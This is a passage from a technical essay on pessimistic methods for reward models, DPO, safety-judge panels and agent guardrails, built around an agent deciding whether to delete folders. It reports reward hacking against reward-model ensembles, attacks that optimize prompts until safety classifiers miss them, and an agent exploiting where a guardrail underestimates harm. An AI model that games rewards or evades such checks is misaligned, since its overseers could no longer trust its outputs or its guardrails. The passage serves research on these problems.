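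Disagreement among the five reward models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the reward models' average, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. Training on the average apparently led the language model to produce answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimism "practically eliminates overoptimization" in best-of-n sampling. But their experiments used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters, and its choices were correct by definition, apart from some that were reversed at random. Real raters can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and every reward model in an ensemble may learn it.

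### Helping or herding

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported a less favorable result with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, each with a different random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times as a reward model, producing 25 reward models per size.

The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary data. The 25 largest ones for summarizing Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Their differences appeared when they were used to select outputs. When one of them picked the highest-scoring of 64 summaries, it scored that summary about 2.2 points above a typical one. Reward models with the same pretraining scored it about 2.0 points above, and those with different pretraining about 1.7, so models with the same pretraining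 shared more of the overestimate.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five. Some ensembles varied only the fine-tuning seed, while others also varied the pretraining. The table gives the share of prompts on which a still larger reward model preferred the chosen answer to one from the original language model:

| Reward | Reddit summaries (best of 64) | Assistant replies (best of 32) |
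|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Giving the ensemble's members different pretraining helped whether their scores were combined by taking the minimum or the average, but the minimum did worse than the average in all four comparisons. Pessimistic rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summaries, where the members' individual errors may have been larger. That explanation would also fit Coste and colleagues' results with small models and noisy labels.

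The minimum is also sensitive to arbitrary offsets between the models' scores. The preference formula depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model can add 5 points to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing its predictions. If one model's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum is always that model's score. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a training term that kept the scores near zero.

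Even the ensembles with different pretraining didn't end reward hacking:

- About half of the assistant's replies turned into lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy.

The ensemble failed to prevent these changes because its members also rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimization can push answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

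### When every member makes the same mistake

The earlier example can be extended with a long, evasive answer whose true quality is 0.2 but which the three reward models score at 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6. Its lowest score is 1.4, compared with 0.5 for the correct answer, so all three rules select it. Its scores vary as much as the correct answer's, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't change the choice between them.

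More models of the same kind wouldn't help much. With 100 models and the same spread, the lowest score for the evasive answer would typically be about 1.3.

A worst-case harm estimate can fail in the same way. Suppose the true probability of harm from an action is 0.2, but five estimators trained on the same incomplete log put it between 0.01 and 0.02. Even the highest estimate is below the guardrail's threshold of 0.05, so the guardrail allows the action. The log is also consistent with much higher estimates, so the small spread among these five understates the ambiguity.

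Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in a formula. Suppose each of J models makes an error c + u<sub>j</sub>, where c is common to all of them, u<sub>j</sub> is the model's own, and these components are independent. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

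If five reward models share a common error, each also has its own independent error, and both kinds of error have a variance of 1, then the models' average error has a variance of 1.2 and their expected disagreement is 0.8. Without the common error, the variance of the average error falls to 0.2, but the expected disagreement stays at 0.8.

They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share and that varies from answer to answer. If long answers are 1 point worse than we thought, and every model overrates them by 1 point more than we thought, the scores are the same as if we had been right. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs further assumptions or outside evidence, such as the results of running code to see whether it works.

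Adding reward models to an ensemble helps, but it does not remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a growing ensemble of unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result. If the models share a bias, training instead approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

Afrin and Shihab also compared rules on 120 math problems, with 32 answers to each from a small language model. Selecting answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and selecting by the minimum score did so for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The test was weak because only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, and most problems had no correct answer among the 32.

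### Pessimism without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely than they were before this training. The change in an answer's probability serves as an implicit reward, which the model can also overoptimize.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, introduced a pessimistic version called PEPO. It works in three steps:

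1. Split the preference data into L equal parts that don't overlap.
2. Train a separate version of the language model on each part, with a slightly modified objective that infers a smaller difference in reward from the same choices.
3. Give each answer the lowest probability that any version gives it, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose two versions give three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The minimums are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. (The full method also puts the versions' implicit rewards on a common scale.)

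Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator also takes the lowest probability for each action, but it would ask its mentor with the remaining probability of 0.3. PEPO has no mentor, so it gives an answer even if its versions hardly agree. Barla and colleagues suggest, as future work, that such a model could reply that it doesn't know.

PEPO provably needs only single-policy coverage, meaning enough data about the answers that one good policy would give. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO also required knowing, at least approximately, the distribution the answers in the data came from. Developers often don't know this, because the answers may come from other companies' models.

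The proof covers a finite list of prompts and answers, and its error bound grows with the number of possible answers, which is extremely large for a language model. The theorem also sets L, the number of versions, at about 3.5 × ln(prompts × answers² / allowed failure probability). With 1,000 prompts, 10 possible answers and a failure probability of 5%, L is 51, but two or three versions were enough to stop overoptimization in the experiments.

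The experiments used the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark to compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model before training. Ordinary DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped significantly, while PEPO's rose and leveled off. PEPO's highest win rate was 76.1% when training a Llama model and 87.2% when training a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. Larger values of L reduced performance in the two 7-billion-parameter models tested, because each version had less training data.

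Splitting the data makes the versions' sampling errors more independent, but it doesn't remove a bias present in all the data. If raters in every part of the data prefer long answers, every version learns to write them. PEPO's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the raters' choices reflect the true reward apart from random noise.

### Listening to the most alarmed judge

Developers also use panels of language models or smaller classifiers to decide whether content is harmful. The worst-case rule for such a panel is to block the content if any model classifies it as harmful.

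Suppose each of three judges misses 20% of harmful items and flags 5% of harmless ones, and the panel flags an item if any judge does. If the judges' errors are independent, the panel misses only 0.8% of harmful items but flags about 14% of harmless ones. If the judges all miss the same harmful items while their false alarms remain independent, the panel still flags about 14% of harmless items but misses 20% of harmful ones, the same as a single judge.

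The benefit also depends on which model is added to the ensemble. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, took 49 harmful prompts that an attack had modified until one classifier scored them as safe. One other classifier caught 75.5% of them, and another caught 93.9%. But the attack hadn't targeted either of these additional classifiers. When an attacker optimized against two related classifiers at once, both scored the prompt as safe in 11 of 20 cases.

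If one judge's flag is enough, the share of harmless prompts flagged depends on each judge's false-alarm rate. One language model that Leong tested as an extra judge flagged 0.7% of harmless prompts. Three judges with that rate would flag at most 2.1%. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, general-purpose language models had an average false-alarm rate of 32.9%. If three judges with that rate erred independently, at least one would flag about 70% of harmless items.

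A milder rule rejects an item only when several judges object. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to check feedback on students' programs. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the panel still caught only 30.9%, and it wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find the best number of votes.

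Other studies measure directly how much judges' errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models were right only 90.9% of the time when they all agreed. A worst-case rule couldn't have caught the other 9.1%, because no model dissented.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. More accurate judges weren't more independent. The frontier models in the study made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when they came from different companies. Panels that mixed frontier and open-weight models did best.

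Judges can also pick up a shared error from what they read. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, gave each of six judges a message in which simulated colleagues asserted the wrong label. The average judge's false-alarm rate rose from 56.5% to 87.5%, and the majority vote flagged every harmless item. The rate of missed harmful items changed little, because the judges followed wrong labels of "unsafe" much more often than wrong labels of "safe". A worst-case rule would also have flagged every harmless item, since it flags anything that a majority flags.

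## Setting the amount of pessimism

Every pessimistic rule has a number that someone has to choose, such as the votes needed to reject an item, the cutoff κ, α, θ, the penalty coefficient λ or the size of an ensemble. Designers can base the choice on four things:

| Basis | How it sets the pessimism | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The set is large enough to contain the truth with a stated probability | The acceptable probability of a miss |
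| Distinguishability | The worst case must be a model that the data could not easily tell from a baseline | The baseline, and how often a test may confuse the two |
| Stakes and attitudes | The threshold follows from costs, and α or θ from people's stated choices | Whose costs and choices count |
| Performance | The designer runs agents with several settings and keeps the best | The settings to try, and the score |

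### Confidence regions that are too large

The κ guardrail relies on coverage, since its bound ensures that the set contains the true model with a stated probability. Designers of offline agents often use a similar set, called a confidence region, which contains the true transition probabilities with, say, 95% probability. The worst-case return over that region is a lower bound on the true return with at least 95% probability.

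The probability that the true harm is below the pessimistic estimate can be much higher than the guaranteed probability, which means the agent is more cautious than the guarantee requires. Suppose a plan has ten steps. Given the data, each step's true harm is normally distributed around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. The smallest region that contains all ten true harms with 95% probability is a ball of radius 4.28. In the worst case within that ball, the total harm is 13.5 above its estimate. But the total has a standard deviation of only 3.16, so there is a 95% probability that it is no more than 5.2 above its estimate.

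*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) explains that the extra caution arises because a confidence region gives a valid worst case for every possible plan at once, including plans whose outcome depends only on step 3. The agent needs a valid worst case only for the plan it will carry out.

The RSVF algorithm starts with a small set of possible probabilities and finds the plan with the best worst case. If the bound for that plan isn't reliable enough, RSVF adjusts the set and tries again. The final set may well leave out the true probabilities, because it only has to include some under which the chosen plan does badly enough to make the bound reliable.

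In a test with one action and five possible next states, Petrik and Russell allowed the bounds to fail 5% of the time. The bounds from confidence regions never failed, while RSVF's failed about 5% of the time, as intended. On larger tasks with many steps, RSVF's bounds never failed either. One likely reason is that RSVF divides the allowed failure rate among all state-action pairs, so with 20 states and 2 actions, a 5% allowance leaves 0.125% for each pair.

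I would be wary of using the smaller sets in a guardrail, because their bounds are reliable only if whoever picks the plan knows no more about the true harm than can be learned from the data. An agent that has learned where the guardrail underestimates harm can propose a plan for which the bound fails. If a region contains the true harm function, its bound holds for every plan, including that one.

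### Conformal prediction

RSVF needs a posterior. Conformal prediction gives a coverage guarantee for any predictor, without a prior, but its sets contain possible *outcomes* instead of models. For example, here is how a designer could use it to predict what a folder contains:

1. Set aside 99 past folders whose contents people have checked, and don't train the predictor on them.
2. Give each folder a score of 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to its actual contents.
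3. Find the 95th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.9.
4. For a new folder, keep every kind of content whose score would be at most 0.9, which means a predicted probability of at least 0.1.

If the new folder comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest, and when it is, the set contains the folder's true contents. This argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 folders is equally likely.

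In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) link these sets to the max-min rule, with the worst case taken over outcomes. Their decision-maker wants to guarantee as much utility as possible with probability 1 − δ, regardless of how bad the remaining cases are. They prove that, for someone who knows only the sets and their coverage, max-min is the best rule in the worst case over all data distributions that fit that coverage. Even someone who knew the true distribution could do no better than apply max-min to well-designed sets.

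They tested this on chest X-rays, with a table of utilities for each condition and action. Here is the part that matters for a patient whose set contains pneumonia and COVID-19:

| Action | Utility if pneumonia | Utility if COVID-19 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Quarantine | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| More tests | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The max-min rule leads to more tests. Maximizing expected utility led to no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With δ = 0.02, Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced this share to below 10%, while average utility fell by less than 5%.

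But the expected-utility rule did better in the table, with the highest average. Anyone who finds its mistakes unacceptable could also have given an untreated infection a utility far below 0.

The guarantee's indifference to the remaining cases is a serious problem if those cases include disasters. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, look for the lowest expected loss instead. They prove that an action's worst-case expected loss is

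$$\ell_{\text{in}} + \delta \max(\ell_{\text{out}} - \ell_{\text{in}},\, 0),$$

where ℓ<sub>in</sub> and ℓ<sub>out</sub> are its largest losses inside and outside the set.

Suppose a folder's set contains only harmless outcomes, so max-min deletes the folder for a gain of 1. Outside the set, somebody needs the files, and the harm of 20 makes deleting worth −19. With a miss rate of δ = 0.05, the lowest possible expected value of deleting is 1 − 0.05 × 20 = 0, which is no better than refusing. If the harm were 100, the value would be −4. In this example, a harmless-looking set justifies deletion only if the miss rate is below the probability of harm at which deleting breaks even.

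Wang and Dobriban's proof assumes 95% coverage for every kind of case, but conformal prediction usually guarantees only 95% on average. A predictor could reach that average by covering every ordinary folder and missing all of the 5% that belong to the legal department. Kiyani and colleagues say their results extend to separate guarantees for each group, but the designer has to specify the groups in advance.

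### UNIQ

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses conformal calibration to adjust an offline agent's caution from state to state. UNIQ builds on an earlier method, IQL, which estimates a state's value from the actions in the log. A setting τ controls how much the better actions count. At τ = 0.5 the estimate is their average value, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the value of the best one. IQL uses the same τ everywhere, while UNIQ sets it as follows:

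1. Hold out 20% of the log.
2. For each held-out step, compare the state's predicted value with the reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. Let q be the 90th percentile of the gaps.
3. In each state, divide the disagreement among the value networks by q to get u.
4. Set

$$\tau = \tau_{\min} + \frac{\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}}{1+e^{5(u-1)}}.$$

If τ can range from 0.5 to 0.9, a state with u = 0.2 gets a τ of 0.89, and one with u = 1.5 gets 0.53. UNIQ also subtracts λ times the disagreement from the predicted value of the next state.

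The conformal guarantee covers the gaps in step 2, but UNIQ compares q with the networks' disagreement, which is a different quantity. Upadhyay therefore describes q as a scale factor rather than a guarantee for each state. It makes disagreement comparable between tasks but doesn't bound the agent's return.

On nine D4RL tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL. EDAC, the ensemble method with diversified networks, averaged 92.9 but needed an estimated ten times as much memory as UNIQ. Upadhyay also tested variants on four of the tasks, with one training run each:

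| Version | Average of four tasks | Hopping robot, medium-replay data |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, λ chosen for each task | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Calibrated, λ = 0 | 57.7 | 58.1 |
| Calibrated, λ = 1 | 48.0 | 13.7 |
| Not calibrated, λ = 1 | 45.2 | 16.1 |

Upadhyay concludes that calibration is critical for the hopping task by comparing the first and last rows, which also differ in λ. With λ fixed at 1, calibration adds only about 3 points to the average and slightly lowers the hopping score. Choosing λ for each task adds about 11 points to the average, so most of the gain comes from a setting that the conformal step doesn't determine.

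### When the agent chooses the cases

A conformal guarantee requires the next case to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, as if all of them were drawn from the same source. An agent that selects its own actions also selects the next case, so this requirement fails.

Suppose the prediction sets miss the true contents of 5% of folders, and the agent looks through 100 folders for one that seems safe to delete. If misses are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one set is wrong. The optimizer's curse applies here too, because the folders that look safest may be the ones whose danger the predictor has missed. The agent's choice could therefore be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

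The agent's actions also affect what it encounters later. Upadhyay acknowledges that a trained policy may visit states unlike those in the calibration data and mentions two possible extensions.

When the calibration cases come from people's choices, one way to correct for the agent choosing differently is to weight the cases. If the ratio of shared to private folders is four times as high among the agent's deletions as among people's, each shared folder in the calibration data counts four times as much as each private one. This requires knowing how the agent's choices differ from people's, and it can't help if the data contain no shared folders.

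The other is to keep adjusting the threshold q after each case:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \delta),$$

where miss<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With δ = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.95η and a success lowers it by 0.05η. The threshold therefore settles only when about one case in 20 is a miss. This works well for delivery times, but it is no use when a single miss could be a disaster.

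A designer could instead calibrate on the agent's own proposals. Before the agent deletes anything, people would check a random sample of the folders it proposes to delete. Those proposals are comparable to later ones as long as the agent and the supply of folders stay the same. Training changes the agent, so the designer would need a new sample after each round.

### What the data could distinguish

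The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent limit pessimism with detection-error probabilities. They start with a baseline model that the decision-maker trusts but suspects is slightly wrong, and then:

1. Choose a strength of caution and find the worst-case model that it leads to.
2. Simulate many datasets of the same size as the real one, half from the baseline and half from the worst-case model.
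3. For each dataset, guess that it came from the model that makes it more probable, and record how often the guess is wrong.
4. If the error rate is below a chosen floor, such as 10%, reduce the caution and repeat.

An error rate of 50% means the data can't distinguish the models at all. A rate near 0 means the decision-maker would almost certainly have noticed if the worst-case model were true.

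Suppose the baseline puts the harm probability of a deletion at 0.01, the log contains ten deletions, and the worst-case model puts it at 0.2. The best guess is the worst-case model if any deletion did harm, and the baseline otherwise. This guess is wrong 9.6% of the time when the baseline is true and 10.7% of the time when the worst-case model is true. The average is just over 10%, so a harm probability of 0.2 barely qualifies. With more data, the limit falls:

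| Deletions in the log | Highest harm probability that qualifies |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 |

This is easier to interpret than a bare value of θ, and the caution shrinks automatically as evidence accumulates. But the 10% floor is a convention, and it doesn't depend on the stakes. It is the same whether the folder holds temporary files or a company's only backup.

The method also doesn't limit pessimism about cases the log doesn't cover. Suppose every logged deletion involved an old folder. A model in which deleting a *new* folder always does harm assigns the log the same probability as the baseline does, so the error rate is 50% however long the log is. The worst-case harm probability for new folders is therefore 1. Cohen and Hutter's twin models pass the test for the same reason.

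### Costs and stated attitudes

A designer can calculate a threshold by dividing the benefit of an action by the size of the possible harm, as in the folder example, where 1/20 gives 0.05. The threshold sets the highest probability of harm the guardrail allows, but not how pessimistic its estimate of that probability should be. To set the pessimism, the designer could ask people about hypothetical cases and estimate their α or θ from the answers.

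Suppose the company's managers look at the folder's three models and say that letting the agent delete it would be as good as a certain gain of 0.40. Under the exponential smooth rule, this answer gives θ = 0.5. Under alpha-maxmin, it gives

α = (0.98 − 0.40) / 3.98 ≈ 0.15.

If the system also considers the earlier one-in-a-million model, in which harm is certain, deleting is worth about 0.36 under the smooth rule and about −1.9 under alpha-maxmin. The system therefore deletes the folder under the first rule and refuses under the second, even though the managers' answer fits both. Further questions could show which rule fits the managers better, but their answers may depend on how the designer asks, as answers did in the experiments on ambiguity aversion.

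It also matters whom the designer asks, because the managers benefit from the free space, while an employee may lose a year of work.

### Counting the same harm twice

The threshold is already as low as 0.05 because the harm of losing the files is set at 20. If the harm were only 2, the threshold would be 0.5. A designer who then argues for the worst-case estimate because losing files is serious has counted the seriousness twice.

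For this folder, the worst-case estimate gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4. Using the posterior average of 0.0132 would be equally cautious only if the loss from harm were set to about 303 instead of 20. A designer who would never have set it that high needs another reason to use the worst case, such as evidence that the weights behind the average are unreliable.

Teams can easily add more layers without noticing. Suppose losing the files would really cost 5. One person raises this to 20 to be safe, another takes the worst case over models, and a third doubles the estimate to allow for errors in the network that produces it:

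| Step | Harm estimate | Cost of harm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | 0.0132 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Raise the cost | 0.0132 | 20 | 0.26 |
| Take the worst case | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| Double the estimate | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |

Each step may seem reasonable, but together they multiply the expected harm by about 120. It is legitimate to correct for a biased estimator and to dislike ambiguity, but the calculation should include each adjustment only once. I think it would help to keep a record of the best estimates of harm and probability, with a separate reason for each adjustment.

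### Tuning on the real task

The most direct method is to run agents with several values of λ in the real environment and keep the value that performs best. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings this way. The method needs no theory of ambiguity, and the results already reflect the ensemble's flaws.

Setting the amount of pessimism by trial and error doesn't work for harms that must never happen, since the trials can cause them. To be 95% sure that a setting leads to harm in fewer than one run in 1,000, a designer needs about 3,000 runs without any harm.

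The designer could instead estimate each agent's performance from the log. Such estimates often have the wrong scale. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) presents a method that can correct this. The method groups states by their predicted value. In a group with a predicted value of 10, the next reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state should also average 10. If the average is 7, the method lowers the group's prediction, and repeats this process until the predictions are consistent.

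The correction can't separate two states that started with the same prediction. If one is worth 5 and the other 15, both keep a prediction of 10. The correction also works poorly where the log has little relevant data. This is a particular problem for choosing λ, because agents with a low λ tend to stray furthest from the log. The designer therefore knows least about the settings most likely to be dangerous.

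### The k-th lowest of N models

Some agents replace λ with a rank. They evaluate a policy under N models, sort the results and use the k-th lowest. With k = 1 this is the worst case, and a higher k is less pessimistic.

A rank can be interpreted as coverage. Suppose the true model is one more draw from the same source as the N models, and nobody used those models to choose the policy. The policy's true value then has a k/(N + 1) probability of falling below the k-th lowest estimate. With N = 10, that is 9% for k = 1 and 45% for k = 5. Reducing it to 1% would take 99 models and k = 1. In practice, the models may not resemble draws from a correct posterior, and an agent that optimizes its policy against them violates the second condition.

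Lin and colleagues object that this rule uses only one model's estimate. Their agent, published in June 2026, instead takes a weighted average of the k lowest estimates. When they replaced the average with one model's estimate from the same k, the mean score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 103 to 92.

The experiments all used N = 10 and k = 5, although the best values differed between datasets. Changing how strongly the weights favored the worst models never moved a score by more than about 5%. This is encouraging for designers who can't tune each task separately, but most of the tasks involved simulated robots from one benchmark, and the scores measured average return, not rare harm.

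### Keeping a range of policies

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) describes HiP3, a method that postpones choosing λ. The paper starts from an experiment with four policies that ranged from bold to cautious. The most cautious did best when the task stayed the same as in the log, and the boldest did best when the task's physics and rewards changed, so no λ chosen beforehand would have suited both cases.

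HiP3 therefore trains a pool of policies offline. It treats high predicted reward and low uncertainty as separate goals, because combining them with fixed weights can miss useful compromises. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on the two goals. With weights that sum to 1, the third policy always scores 0.45 and one of the other two scores at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the compromise. On four tasks, HiP3 averaged 82.1 with its own pool and 62.6 with a pool trained on five fixed weightings.

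When the agent starts work, HiP3 ranks the policies by trying them on the new task and keeps the best few. A second algorithm then picks one at every step, depending on the current state, and learns from the rewards. Across 12 changed tasks, HiP3 averaged 77.3 after 100,000 steps of live experience, compared with 59.4 for the next-best method in the main comparison. On average, it used its most frequent policy for only 42% of the steps, which suggests that the right amount of caution varies within a task.

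The algorithm that picks the policy is optimistic. It adds a bonus to policies whose results in similar states are still uncertain, so that they get tried. It can detect that a bold policy is dangerous only by letting that policy act, and performance also tends to drop at the start of live training. Ranking the policies from the log instead of by trial runs lowered the average score on four tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4, but the agent still needed the live steps that followed. HiP3 is therefore a reasonable way to set pessimism when mistakes are minor and reversible, as they would be if the server agent deleted only folders with backups.
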